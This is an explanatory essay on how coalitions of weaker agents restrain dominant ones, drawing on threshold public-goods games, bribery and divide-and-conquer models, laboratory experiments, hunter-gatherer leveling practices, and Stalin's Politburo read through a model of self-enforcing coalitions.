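# How coalitions of weaker agents constrain stronger ones

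## Why the strong often meet no resistance, and what resistance needs

A coalition is a set of agents (people, firms, states or other decision-makers) that act together against, or without, some other agent. Weaker agents form coalitions mostly in response to a dominant agent, one that can defeat or exploit each of them one at a time, such as a king facing his merchants or a large state among small neighbors. These coalitions often fail to form, so five agents that are together stronger than a sixth may still submit to it for years while it exploits each of them.

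The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, thought nothing more surprising than the ease with which the few govern the many, since "Force is always on the side of the governed". He argued that rulers depend on opinion. Part of this is the opinion that the government is useful or has a right to rule. But Hume also argued that a tyrant's own bodily force does not reach far, and that the rest of the tyrant's power to frighten depends on each subject's guess about what the other subjects think. On this account, people who all detest a ruler can go on obeying because each expects the others to obey.

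### Five against one

A small game models this situation. In each round, a dominant agent tries to take 3 units from each of five others, 15 in all. Each of the five decides whether to resist without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who resists loses 1 unit, whether or not the resistance succeeds. If three or more resist, the dominant agent takes nothing. If fewer resist, it takes 3 units from each of the five, so each resister loses 4 in total.

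| Number of others who resist | Result for a member that resists | Result for a member that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −4 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 or 4 | −1 | 0 |

A set of choices, one for each agent, is an equilibrium if no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. "Nobody resists" is an equilibrium because each member loses 3 and would lose 4 by resisting alone. "Exactly three resist" is also an equilibrium. Each resister loses 1 and would lose 3 by quitting, because the coalition would then be too small. The other two members lose nothing and would lose 1 by joining. No other number of resisters is an equilibrium. With one or two, resistance fails, and with four or five, it would still succeed with one fewer, so in either case any resister would lose 1 less by quitting.

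Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analyzed the general form of this game, in which a group gets a shared benefit only if enough members contribute, in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*. Dufwenberg and Patel (2014) separated two difficulties in it, efficiency and coordination, in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*. The efficiency problem is that the five lose 15 in total when nobody resists and only 3 when three do, but no member alone can move the group from the first equilibrium to the second. The coordination problem is that any of ten different trios could resist successfully, and every member would prefer a trio that leaves it out.

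The two who stay out do best. They are free riding, which means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it. A collective action problem is a situation in which all would gain if enough of them acted, but each prefers to leave the effort to others. The three resisters stay because each is pivotal, meaning the coalition would not be strong enough without that member. In a coalition of four, nobody is pivotal, so the fourth member leaves.

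Adding victims does not necessarily make resistance more likely to succeed. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, studied groups that cannot agree on who will act, so that every member resists with the same probability. With the numbers above, their formula gives a best equilibrium in which each of the five resists with a probability of about 0.62 and the group succeeds about 72 percent of the time. If a sixth victim joins and three resisters still suffice, the success rate drops to about 58 percent. With a seventh, resisting is never worthwhile because one member's resistance is too unlikely to be decisive, and the only equilibrium in which all behave alike is the one where nobody resists. Nöldeke and Peña proved that success becomes less likely as such groups grow, and read this as support for the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument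 that larger groups are worse at serving their common interests. The result depends on members being identical and unable to assign roles, so a larger group can avoid this problem if it is organized enough to meet and name its three resisters.

### The price of a deserter

Suppose the three resisters have formed a coalition and the dominant agent is getting nothing. It can still try to divide and conquer by bribing, sparing or threatening some of the members. Each pivotal member loses 1 by resisting instead of 3 by submitting, so resisting is worth 2 to it and a bribe of 2.5 is enough to win it over. The member that takes the bribe ends the round at −0.5 instead of −1, the coalition collapses, and the dominant agent collects its 15 again, keeping 12.5 after the bribe. The two loyal resisters end at −4, worse off than if they had never resisted. Exempting one member from the levy works nearly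 as well, since it leaves the dominant agent with 12.

Bribery can work because the deserter weighs the bribe against its own gain from resistance, while the dominant agent weighs it against the takings from all five. If the members outside the coalition stood ready to replace a deserter, the dominant agent would have to bribe three of the five, for a total of 7.5, which is still less than it would take from all five. A longer horizon doesn't help by itself either. If one desertion ended the coalition for ten rounds, the deserter would want more than 20, but the dominant agent would stand to gain 150.

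Members can instead impose a sanction, which is a penalty for breaking a rule. If a deserter faces a penalty *p*, the bribe must exceed 2 + *p*. Bribery stops being worthwhile only when 2 + *p* reaches 15, so *p* must be at least 13. That is more than four times what the dominant agent takes from a member in a round, so a coalition may have to use a penalty from outside the dispute, such as expulsion from a market the deserter depends on.

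Even these figures overstate the coalition's strength, because the dominant agent may never have to pay the bribe it offers. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) considers an outsider that promises committee members a small amount for voting its way, plus full compensation if their vote turns out to be decisive. The dominant agent can make a similar offer to the five, promising each of them slightly more than 2 for staying out, payable only if exactly two others resist. Staying out is now better for a member whose choice is decisive, and it was already better for a member whose choice is not. The equilibrium with three resisters therefore no longer exists. Nobody resists, so nobody's choice is decisive and the dominant agent pays nothing.

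The trick works only if the dominant agent can see who did what, the members believe its promises, and they care only about the outcome. Dal Bó found that costless capture disappears when members answer individually for their votes or can make binding agreements with each other. In the five-agent game, a penalty above 1 on anyone who stays out, whatever the result, is enough to force the dominant agent to spend real money.

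Simpler bribes, which depend only on what the recipient does, cost more but work in a similar way. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, give the example of a committee of three in which two votes carry a proposal, and each member privately dislikes the proposal by some amount between 0 and 1. To be certain of winning, a briber must pay 1 each if it approaches two members, for a total of 2, but only about 0.3 each if it approaches all three, for a total of 0.9. The third bribe makes each member's vote less likely to decide the outcome, and a member who expects the proposal to pass anyway will accept a smaller bribe.

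*Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* (Spier and Che, 2008) models a lawsuit in which one defendant makes separate offers to many plaintiffs, who would face fixed costs if they went to court. In the model, the plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and they do worse the more of them there are. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) describes other tactics, such as sabotaging communication and imposing penalties, with examples from labor law to imperial rule.

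### Divide and conquer in the laboratory

Real people are less selfish than the agents in these models, and some will pay to stop an exploiter even when it does not profit them. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested how willing people are to do this, using a game in which a leader and two responders represented a ruler and two groups. The leader could take from one or both responders, and the attempt failed only if both paid to challenge it. A leader who took from one could give part of the proceeds to the other.

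Leaders quickly learned not to exploit both responders at once. In the first ten rounds, joint resistance defeated 69 percent of these attempts, and after that, 95.5 percent of all exploitation was divide-and-conquer. In the later rounds, leaders who met new responders each time exploited someone in 92.5 percent of rounds. Letting the responders exchange private, non-binding messages reduced this to 75.3 percent. Keeping the same three people together for 50 rounds, without messages, reduced it to 67.4 percent, and doing both reduced it to below 45 percent.

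Repetition helped the responders less than one might hope because it also helped the leaders, who remembered who had resisted them. In nine of the eight-round games where exploitation took hold, only the favored responder resisted at the start, and in eight of those nine the leader targeted that responder next. When the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance nearly tripled, from 8.4 to 24.8 percent of attempts.

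The messages that mattered most came from the favored responder, whose help the victim needed. If the favored responder did not announce an intention to resist, joint resistance occurred at most 4 percent of the time. If both responders announced it, the rate was between 48 and 70 percent. A purely selfish favorite would have no reason to keep such a promise, so the messages most likely worked by letting the less selfish participants find each other. The participants were students playing for modest sums, and a tyrant's subjects risk much more. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of exploitation and resistance.

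### The tasks of a coalition

It is easier for a coalition to be strong enough on paper to restrain a dominant agent than to restrain it for long. Lasting restraint requires the coalition to do at least six things.

1. Notice the abuse. In the game everyone sees the 3 units go. A real dominant agent can take from one member at a time, or under some pretext, so that nobody sees the total.
2. Agree that it is abuse. If three of the five regard the levy as a fair price for protection, only two remain to resist it, and two are too few.
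3. Act together. Each member needs grounds to expect that enough others will move at the same time, since those who move alone end at −4.
4. Share the cost. Someone has to be among the three. If the five take turns, each pays 0.6 a round on average, and nobody rides free for long.
5. Punish deserters, heavily enough to outbid the dominant agent.
6. Keep the coalition's own leaders from becoming the next dominant agent. An officer who can impose a penalty of 13 on any member has more to threaten with than the agent that took 3.

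The fifth task is harder still because a coalition's threat against deserters is often not credible, meaning that it would not be in the members' interest to carry it out when the time came. Once the coalition has collapsed, punishing the culprit takes effort and recovers none of the loss, and a member weighing a bribe can see that in advance. The laboratory leaders' threat was credible because they lost nothing by switching victims. One remedy is for each member to hand over a deposit of 13 beforehand, which the others divide if that member deserts. The others would then gain by carrying out the threat. But someone has to hold the deposits, which leads to the sixth task.

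The dominant agent also has trouble making its promises credible. Once it has broken the coalition, it has little reason to keep rewarding the member that helped. A member that helps remove one colleague may be the next one removed. The model of successive purges formalizes this danger.

### What an institution adds

A coalition can form for one quarrel and then dissolve, but an institution is a lasting set of rules, with a way to decide when they have been broken and what happens then. It has no strength beyond that of its members, and it works by changing what each expects the others to do. If members agree on a written limit on the levy in calm times, they don't have to argue later about whether this year's levy is too high. A roster settles whose turn it is to resist. When a court or assembly declares a breach, members can all act at the same time, and its records keep a deserter from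 later passing as loyal.

Rules can also remove the risk of going first. Palfrey and Rosenthal studied a version of their game in which contributors get their money back if too few come forward. Dufwenberg and Patel explain that a lone contributor then loses nothing by trying, so a member no longer strictly prefers to hold back when nobody else contributes. A pledge to resist that binds only once three of the five members have signed would remove the risk in the same way.

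When the dominant agent is a king or a great power, there is usually no higher authority to enforce these rules. The arrangement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep it, given what the others will do. The dominant agent will respect a limit only while it expects to lose more than it gains from a breach. An institution also gives the dominant agent a new target. If a council declares breaches by majority vote, Dal Bó's briber could capture it for nothing.

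The ten cases that follow provide evidence of how groups have handled these six tasks in practice. They range from hunter-gatherer bands to the response of middle-sized powers to advanced AI in 2026. In each, one party has, or threatens to gain, an advantage over each of the others alone, and the others have some prospect of restraining it together. Successful coalitions are easier to find because they leave charters and treaties, while people who never dared to resist leave little trace. If we studied only successes, resistance would look easier than it is, and we could not tell which tasks matter most. The cases therefore include failures, among them the colleagues who did not stop Stalin and a trade court that its strongest member brought to a halt.

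## Hunter-gatherer bands that restrain would-be leaders

Nomadic hunter-gatherers live in bands of a few dozen people, and in most that anthropologists have described, nobody can give the others orders. Researchers once attributed this mainly to circumstances, since people who carry everything they own cannot pile up wealth, and a chief cannot keep followers for long in a camp whose members come and go. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm pointed out that this kind of equality appears in very different environments, and argued that band members create it on purpose. On this account, a band has a reversed hierarchy, in which the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

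Boehm wanted to explain why people in bands live as equals when chimpanzees, gorillas, bonobos, and people in kingdoms and modern states live in hierarchies. He argued that people everywhere like to dominate and hate being dominated. In a band, everyone except the would-be leader shares an interest in not being dominated, and the group is small enough to act on it.

### From ridicule to killing

Boehm collected examples of the sanctions followers use against people who put themselves above the others. These range from criticism and ridicule, through disobedience and desertion, to expulsion and killing.

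Bands restrain would-be leaders mostly by mild means. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm retells an account that the anthropologist Richard Lee collected among the !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari. A hunter who has killed a large animal must come home, sit down quietly and say that he saw hardly anything. The people who fetch the meat then complain loudly that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told Lee that a young man who kills much meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants, and that someday his pride will make him kill somebody. The healer said they call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

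The others mock the hunter before he has done anything wrong. Nobody risks much by joining in a joke that the whole camp is making, whereas resisting was risky in the game of five against one. The !Kung also have a rule that gives the best hunters less to boast about. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal gets the credit for the kill and the job of handing out the meat. Because the men often trade arrows, the owner may have stayed at home that day.

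If a leader starts giving orders anyway, the others may ignore them, deliberately disobey or find another leader, according to *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of four African groups. They may also move to another camp. A band can also exclude someone without sending them away. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived as the adopted daughter of a family among the Utku, an Inuit people of northern Canada who strongly disapprove of anger and assertiveness. When she violated these standards, the band kept her at the edge of its social life for three months.

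Killing is the last resort. Boehm's 1993 article cites reports that !Kung communities executed extremely aggressive men, that Aboriginal Australians in parts of Arnhem Land killed men who tried to dominate them, and that the Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders. A band can kill its leader fairly easily because he has no bodyguards or police. Where clans avenge their dead, killing a bully can start a feud unless his own clan kills him.

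These sanctions work only if the group stays together. Boehm argues in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that a band needs near-unanimity before it punishes anyone, because if only a bare majority condemns someone, that person's friends may fight back, and a split band is worse than one bully. Gossip helps the members find out whether they agree before anyone takes a risk. Private messages gave the responders in Cason and Mui's laboratory a similar chance, though band members have known each other for years and have much more information.

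Boehm drew on a survey of several hundred small societies, including tribes that farmed or herded as well as foragers. Few ethnographers describe followers restraining a leader or a bully, so Boehm used every source that did rather than a random sample, and also looked for small societies that had powerful rulers. The survey can therefore show that people use these sanctions on several continents, but not how often they try them or how often they fail. Only a few of several hundred studies of foragers describe an open political crisis in detail. Boehm thought this was because anthropologists rarely stay long enough to see one, since people mostly behave themselves when they know they would otherwise be punished. However, the reports would look the same if such crises were simply rare.

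### How weak individuals come to stand together

Boehm's thesis assumes that the weaker members of a band will take each other's side. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, built a computer model in which this can happen even though nobody plans a coalition or calculates its benefits. Each member of a group has an affinity toward each other member, which is a number that can be positive or negative and starts at zero. The simulation then repeats these steps:

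1. Two members, whom the program picks at random, start a quarrel.
2. Each of the others notices it with a fixed probability, which the model calls awareness. The standard value is one half.
3. Anyone who notices considers one of the two quarrelers, again at random, and may help. The probability is close to 0 for an enemy, 5 percent for someone toward whom the affinity is zero, and close to 1 for a firm friend. A member who does not help the first quarreler considers the other in the same way.
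4. One side wins, with a probability that depends on the strength of both sides.
5. Affinities change. Those who won together gain 1 toward each other, those who lost together gain 0.5, and opponents lose 0.5. All affinities also fade toward zero over time.

At first, bystanders rarely help. In a group of 20, about nine of the 18 bystanders notice a quarrel, and on average fewer than one of them joins in.

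When members do join in, numbers count for more than individual strength. A side's strength is the average strength of its members times the square of their number, and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total strength. If an agent of strength 10 faces three agents of strength 4, the single agent's side has a strength of 10 × 1² = 10 and the other side has 4 × 3² = 36, so the three win with a probability of 36/46, or about 78 percent. If individual strengths were added instead, the three would have 12 against 10 and would win about 55 percent of the time. One of them alone would win about 29 percent of the time.

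Under the rule, a strong agent also benefits from recruiting a member of the coalition. If one of the three changes sides, the new pair counts for 7 × 2² = 28 against 16 for the remaining two, and wins about 64 percent of the time.

This square law comes from the theory of warfare and suits battles in which every fighter can strike any enemy. It doesn't fit wrestling with a stronger man well, since only a few people can reach him at once. Boehm thought hunting weapons made rebellion much safer, because a weaker man with a spear could kill a stronger one from a distance.

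In a model by Gavrilets and colleagues, members who win together develop more affinity, which makes them more likely to help each other, and larger sides win more often. Because of this feedback, a small change in the settings can take the group suddenly from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always support each other. Any one of these changes can have that effect: a larger group, members who are more aware of quarrels or readier to step in, help that depends more strongly on affinity, or affinities that fade more slowly.

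The group was still unequal, because members of the same alliance did about equally well, whatever their individual strength, but members of different alliances could do very differently. A single alliance of the whole group became the usual outcome only after Gavrilets and colleagues added births and deaths to their model and let newcomers inherit most of the friendships and enmities of a parent or role model. Larger alliances then won more quarrels and so gained more newcomers, and within several generations one alliance could include everyone.

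Such an alliance could also break up. In some runs it was fairly stable while at least one outsider remained to quarrel with, but its members fell out soon after the last outsider joined. Gavrilets and colleagues estimated that an alliance of everyone can last only if the four changes in affinity (for shared victory, shared defeat, and each side's view of the other) have a positive average. The standard values average 0.125. If members who lost together blamed each other, so that their affinity fell by 0.5 instead of rising by 0.5, the average would be −0.125 and the alliance could not last.

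Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, found a similar jump in a model of selfish individuals who form coalitions by gossiping. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' dominance scores, multiplied by a factor for how well they can gossip. In a group of 15, the strongest individual stayed on top until this factor reached 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.35, the whole group sometimes ruled together, and above 0.35 it always did. When Calmettes and Weiss added free riders, the jump came only slightly later, at 0.18. But this test was lenient, because the program gave each possible coalition a random level of cooperation and kept searching until it found a strong one. The final coalition's level was always above 95 percent, and a real band cannot keep drawing new members until it reaches that level.

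Both models support the claim that a leveling coalition can form without much planning. They do not test whether it would survive an opponent who tried to divide it, because the strong individual in them never bribes, spares or threatens anyone. Gavrilets and colleagues suggested that larger brains could have taken early humans across the threshold by improving their memory and their awareness of other people's quarrels. They acknowledged that nobody has measured whether apes and humans are on opposite sides of that threshold.

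### Four African groups compared

Thomson and colleagues looked for leveling practices in 666 paragraphs from 73 ethnographic documents. The paragraphs describe four groups that probably share no recent ancestry: the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, the San of southern Africa, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. They set aside 123 paragraphs that mentioned nothing relevant and sorted the rest by six mechanisms: moving between camps, open access to resources and knowledge, sharing, leadership without the power to coerce, decisions by consensus, and the enforcement of social norms. The table covers three of these mechanisms and gives the percentage of each group's paragraphs that mention each one.

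| Group | Relevant paragraphs | Moving between camps | Sharing and transfer | Enforcing norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 160 | 24% | 24% | 72% |
| San | 307 | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| Hadza | 33 | 48% | 30% | 48% |
| Okiek | 43 | 5% | 19% | 30% |

These percentages measure what ethnographers wrote about, which may differ from what people did most often. The Hadza and Okiek figures also come from few paragraphs. Thomson and colleagues chose groups that had shaped the theory of egalitarian societies, so the theory's fit with them is not very surprising.

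The contrast with the Okiek is more informative. The other three groups traditionally had what anthropologists call immediate-return economies, in which people eat food soon after they get it and store little. The Okiek economy relied more on delayed returns. Okiek families inherited beehives and livestock, their lineages held rights to the honey in particular tracts of forest, and councils settled disputes and set compensation. The Okiek also had no chiefs with the power to command, but they used fewer leveling practices.

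Thomson and colleagues conclude that people in all three immediate-return groups formed morally united coalitions to suppress anyone who acted as a superior. Most of their evidence for such coalitions concerns the Mbuti and the San. Any Mbuti can stand in the middle of the camp and harangue everyone present, and being pointed at or named is mortifying. Among the San, several people generally have to act together to deal with someone who behaves like a big shot. The Hadza rely more on individual action. They move away from people they dislike, and because the men have bows and poisoned arrows, a bully has to worry that any one of them might shoot from hiding.

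### Equality without generosity

In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) object to defining these societies by an equality they do not have. They document inequalities in seven areas of life, including leadership, gender, property and reproduction. They propose to call a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own status, autonomy and access to resources. Boehm had already conceded part of this, writing that foragers aim at a respect that leaves each person free rather than at absolute equality, and that leveling mostly targeted adult men, who hunt the large game and commit nearly all the killings.

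Researchers disagree about how much a band's shared values explain its equality. Boehm treated them as a cause, because people who share values know what to punish. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden put more weight on self-interest and circumstances, with collective leveling as one process among several. If they are right, equality should weaken when people settle down, and Thomson and colleagues cite cases where it did. Some !Kung who settled acquired central leaders and differences in wealth, and competition for leadership increased among the Lanoh of Malaysia after they moved into larger communities. But mobility is neither necessary for political equality nor enough to produce it. The Tsimane of Bolivia farm and still decide by consensus, while the Datoga, herders who share territory with the Hadza and also move often, have powerful household heads and large inequalities.

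Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) also describes an experiment in which Stibbard-Hawkes and other researchers tested what the Hadza do when they can choose for themselves. In the usual "dictator game", a player decides how many tokens to give to a partner, who has no say. Hunter-gatherers often give away less in this game than Americans or Europeans. The researchers changed the rules so that players could also take from their partner. Of the players who started with more food than their partner, only 40.9 percent gave some away, and 30 percent took even more. Of those who started with less, 58.8 percent took some, often more than they needed to make the shares equal. The most common choice was to take everything. On average, the result was fairly equal only when the player had started with less.

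Stibbard-Hawkes concludes that the Hadza stay fairly equal largely through demand sharing, in which people with little insist on a share from people with more. This challenges the view that foragers share because they are unusually generous, but not Boehm's thesis, in which people would like to dominate each other. The experiment does raise the question of how much of the leveling needs a coalition. If each person demands a share independently, wealth can even out without anyone organizing resistance, and there is no coalition for a strong man to break up. But a strong man in a real camp can refuse a demand, which the partner in the game could not do, and he may give in because the rest of the camp would otherwise call him stingy and exclude him.

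### Leaving the bully alone

People may also limit a bully by avoiding him. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, simulated 20 agents who visit each other and compete over something of value. In each meeting, the visitor and the host each choose either to demand it (a "hawk") or to defer (a "dove"). In the main setup, a hawk that meets a dove gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4, while two doves get 0.6 each. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one gets *f*, which is between 0 and 1, and the other gets nothing.

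Agents can avoid costly fights by following a convention, for example that the host always defers to the visitor. Once *f* exceeds 0.4, the top-ranked agent has no reason to follow it, because it gets more by fighting a hawk than by deferring to one. If the agents meet at random, more of them become bullies as *f* rises. At around 0.7, the convention collapses, and the top half of the group always demands while the bottom half always defers.

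If the agents can learn whom to visit, most of them keep the convention however large *f* is. They stop visiting the bullies, who make up at most about a fifth of the group. In another version, an agent's rank depends on its past earnings. Bullies then lose visitors, income and eventually rank, which teaches them to cooperate again. They become popular and rich, and eventually return to bullying. In the long run, every agent spends a similar amount of time at each rank, and their earnings even out. Agents can avoid bullies without acting together, so this method avoids free riding and desertion.

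Avoiding a bully is easier in the model than it often is in real life. Agents can stop visiting a bully, but they cannot stop the bully from visiting them. Those visits do little harm in the model, because a host who defers still gets 0.4, whereas a real victim may lose from every meeting. Foley and colleagues also assume that bullies cannot prevent others from changing partners. Where people cannot choose whom they deal with, the results for random meetings are the better guide.

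Nomads fit the model's assumptions better than most people do. In the game of five against one, anyone who would lose less than 3 units by leaving would do better to leave than to meet the demand, whatever the others did. A dominant agent who knew this would have to demand less than people would lose by leaving. People with fields, food stores or beehives lose more when they leave, which may be partly why the Okiek leveled less. People who cannot move may still be able to refuse to trade, as medieval merchants did when they organized boycotts of rulers.

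### How far back it goes

Boehm believed that bands had restrained their bullies for tens of thousands of years before farming began. He argued in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (2000) that people of the Late Paleolithic lived in small mobile bands, with no sign of settled life even 25,000 years ago, and that recent foragers who live that way are all politically egalitarian. The anthropologists Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki questioned the comparison with recent foragers in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022). As Thomson and colleagues summarize their argument, recent foragers are a poor guide to the distant past because many live on marginal land and deal regularly with farmers. Singh and Glowacki think that settled and unequal societies were more common before agriculture than most anthropologists have assumed.

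Boehm's reply would have to rest largely on the absence of early settlements, which is weak evidence because so little survives from the period. But the objection does not change what ethnographers saw among the !Kung or the Mbuti, so there is better evidence that small groups can restrain their strongest members than that our ancestors generally did.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham's argument depends more heavily on the claim about prehistory. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he proposed that groups of men had been killing their most violent members for at least 300,000 years. In his account, hot-tempered men therefore left fewer descendants, and humans became calmer, much as animals do under domestication. He cites executions in recent small societies and changes in human skulls, such as shorter faces, that resemble the differences between domestic animals and their wild ancestors.

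This evidence is indirect. Nobody can tell from a skull with a shorter face whether groups were executing bullies, and gentler men may have had more children for other reasons, such as women preferring them. The recorded executions are recent and few, and nobody can calculate from them what share of violent men died this way in prehistory. Wrangham's hypothesis requires that share to have been large enough, for long enough, to change what people inherited.

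A group that can kill a bully can also punish someone who has done no harm. After a series of deaths, members of one Mbuti camp exiled another member whom they accused of witchcraft. The need for near-unanimous agreement can protect a person from a hostile faction, but not from the suspicion of the whole camp.

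## Stalin's Politburo and a model of who survives a power struggle

In Boehm's account, a band that removes a bully goes back to living as equals. The leaders of the Soviet Communist Party also united against colleagues they feared, but each victory made one of the victors more dangerous to the rest. These leaders sat on the Politburo, the small committee that ran the party and therefore the state. *Politburo composition, 1917-1949*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, lists five full members in March 1919, among them Vladimir Lenin, Leon Trotsky, Lev Kamenev and Joseph Stalin. By the summer of 1924, Lenin was dead and the committee had seven full members. Stalin was the only one of those seven still alive by the end of August 1940.

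### Allies who became targets

When Lenin fell ill in 1922, several of his colleagues feared that Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, would succeed him. Stalin, Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev allied to prevent it. Stalin had recently become General Secretary, a post that let him choose local party officials, and Lenin dictated notes urging the party to remove him from it. Lenin died in January 1924. *Lenin's Succession*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, recounts that the three allies steered the party congress away from the question of Stalin's removal that May. Stalin kept his post and then changed allies twice.

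| Years | Stalin's main allies | Their target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–1924 | Zinoviev, Kamenev | Trotsky | Trotsky lost control of the army in January 1925 |
| 1925–1927 | Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov, Mikhail Tomsky | Zinoviev and Kamenev, with Trotsky from 1926 | All three lost their Politburo seats by October 1926 and their party membership by December 1927 |
| 1928–1930 | Vyacheslav Molotov, Kliment Voroshilov and other newer members | Bukharin, Rykov, Tomsky | All three lost their seats between November 1929 and December 1930 |

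The Trotskyist writer Tony Cliff puts Trotsky's defeat in 1924 first among the causes of Stalin's split with Zinoviev and Kamenev, because the three no longer had a common rival to unite them. Zinoviev and Kamenev could have used Trotsky's help when they broke with Stalin in 1925. But in 1924 Trotsky had reminded the whole party that they had opposed the 1917 uprising, and he kept quiet throughout 1925. By the time he joined forces with them, Stalin and Bukharin had the majority. In July 1928 Bukharin himself secretly visited Kamenev to talk about resisting Stalin, but by then Kamenev had no power left to offer.

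Stalin had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in August 1936, after a show trial. Tomsky killed himself the same month. Bukharin and Rykov were shot in March 1938, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico in August 1940.

### Coalitions that survive their own victory

Three economists have modeled struggles of this kind. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, asked which coalition ends up ruling when any winning coalition can turn on its own members. A later version appeared in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Each agent in the model has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. The struggle then runs as follows:

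1. One agent proposes a coalition, and the agents in it vote.
2. If those in favor hold more than half of the power of everyone still present, the coalition eliminates everyone outside it. Nobody it eliminates can return.
3. The survivors can do the same to each other.
4. When they stop, they divide a prize in proportion to their power.

Each agent wants above all to be among the final survivors. It also wants the other survivors to have as little power as possible, because that makes its own share larger. No agent can commit to stopping after one purge or to dividing the prize differently, and all of them foresee what will happen in later rounds.

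A coalition is self-enforcing in this model if no group within it can profitably take over. Checking this starts with the smallest coalitions. A single agent is self-enforcing because nobody is left to attack it. A larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing group within it holds more than half of the coalition's power.

Two agents therefore never form a self-enforcing coalition unless they are equally powerful, because the stronger one would have more than half of their joint power and could eliminate the other. Among three unequal agents, no pair threatens the third, because the weaker member of the pair knows it would be eliminated next and refuses to join. The only threat is an agent with more power than the other two combined. In larger groups, too, a majority is no threat if it would go on to eliminate some of its own members, because those members would refuse to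 join.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that every such struggle has at least one ruling coalition, and exactly one if no two coalitions have equal power. If the whole group is self-enforcing, everyone survives. Otherwise, the survivors are the self-enforcing majority with the least total power.

### Two struggles among four

Suppose four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 in one struggle, and 2, 4, 7 and 10 in another. In both, the strongest agent has less than half of the total power, so it cannot win alone. No pair is self-enforcing, so the outcome depends on the groups of three, each of which has a majority.

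| Powers of the three | Share of total power | Strongest against the other two | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 of 22 | 5 against 7 | Yes |
| 3, 4, 10 | 17 of 22 | 10 against 7 | No |
| 3, 5, 10 | 18 of 22 | 10 against 8 | No |
| 4, 5, 10 | 19 of 22 | 10 against 9 | No |
| 2, 4, 7 | 13 of 23 | 7 against 6 | No |
| 2, 4, 10 | 16 of 23 | 10 against 6 | No |
| 2, 7, 10 | 19 of 23 | 10 against 9 | No |
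| 4, 7, 10 | 21 of 23 | 10 against 11 | Yes |

In the first struggle, the three weaker agents eliminate the strongest and stay together. The agent with power 10 would like to recruit two of them against the third, but nobody accepts because it would then be stronger than its two partners combined. After the strongest agent is eliminated, the agents with power 4 and 5 could eliminate the one with 3, but the agent with 4 refuses because it would be left alone with a stronger partner.

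In the second struggle, the three weaker agents together also have enough power to win. But once the strongest was gone, the agent with 7 would outweigh the other two and rule alone. The agents with 2 and 4 foresee this and do not join a coalition against the strongest. The agents with 4, 7 and 10 unite instead and eliminate the weakest.

A coalition of the weak thus needs balance among its members as well as a majority. In the second struggle, the weakest agent has 2 units and is eliminated. If it had 3.5, it and the agent with 4 would together outweigh the one with 7. The three could then trust each other, and they would eliminate the strongest agent instead.

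Power can therefore be a handicap, and Acemoglu and colleagues point out that agents may want to give up some of it to become acceptable partners. If the agent with 10 in the first struggle could reduce its power to 4.5, it would rule with the agents that have 3 and 4 and receive 39 percent of the prize instead of nothing. The agent with 5 would be left out. But the others would have to believe that the agent that gave up power could not regain it.

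Self-enforcing coalitions are also fragile, because under majority rule adding or removing a single member always makes them unstable. When a newcomer joins, either the old coalition outweighs the newcomer and can eliminate it, or the newcomer outweighs the old coalition and can rule alone. A coalition that has just lost a member cannot be stable either. If it were, adding that member back would produce an unstable coalition, but the original coalition was stable. Among agents of nearly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable, where each size is one more than twice the previous one. A single death can therefore start a purge in a group whose members had been safe together for years.

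### Stalin's colleagues and the model's assumptions

The 2008 version of the paper represents the Politburo as five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Together, the four weaker members have 22 and could eliminate the strongest, but the member with 10 will not help because the other three would then eliminate him, as in the first struggle above. All five therefore survive. If any of the four weaker members dies, the one with 20 outweighs the rest and rules alone. If the one with 20 dies, the three weakest eliminate the one with 10.

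Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin compare this last case with the events of 1953. Stalin died in March, and Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the security police, looked like the strongest of his successors. The others arrested Beria in June and had him shot in December. The economists also compare the loss of a weaker member with the suicides of Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, which came before the mass executions of 1937 and 1938. This comparison is less convincing, because Tomsky had been off the Politburo since 1930.

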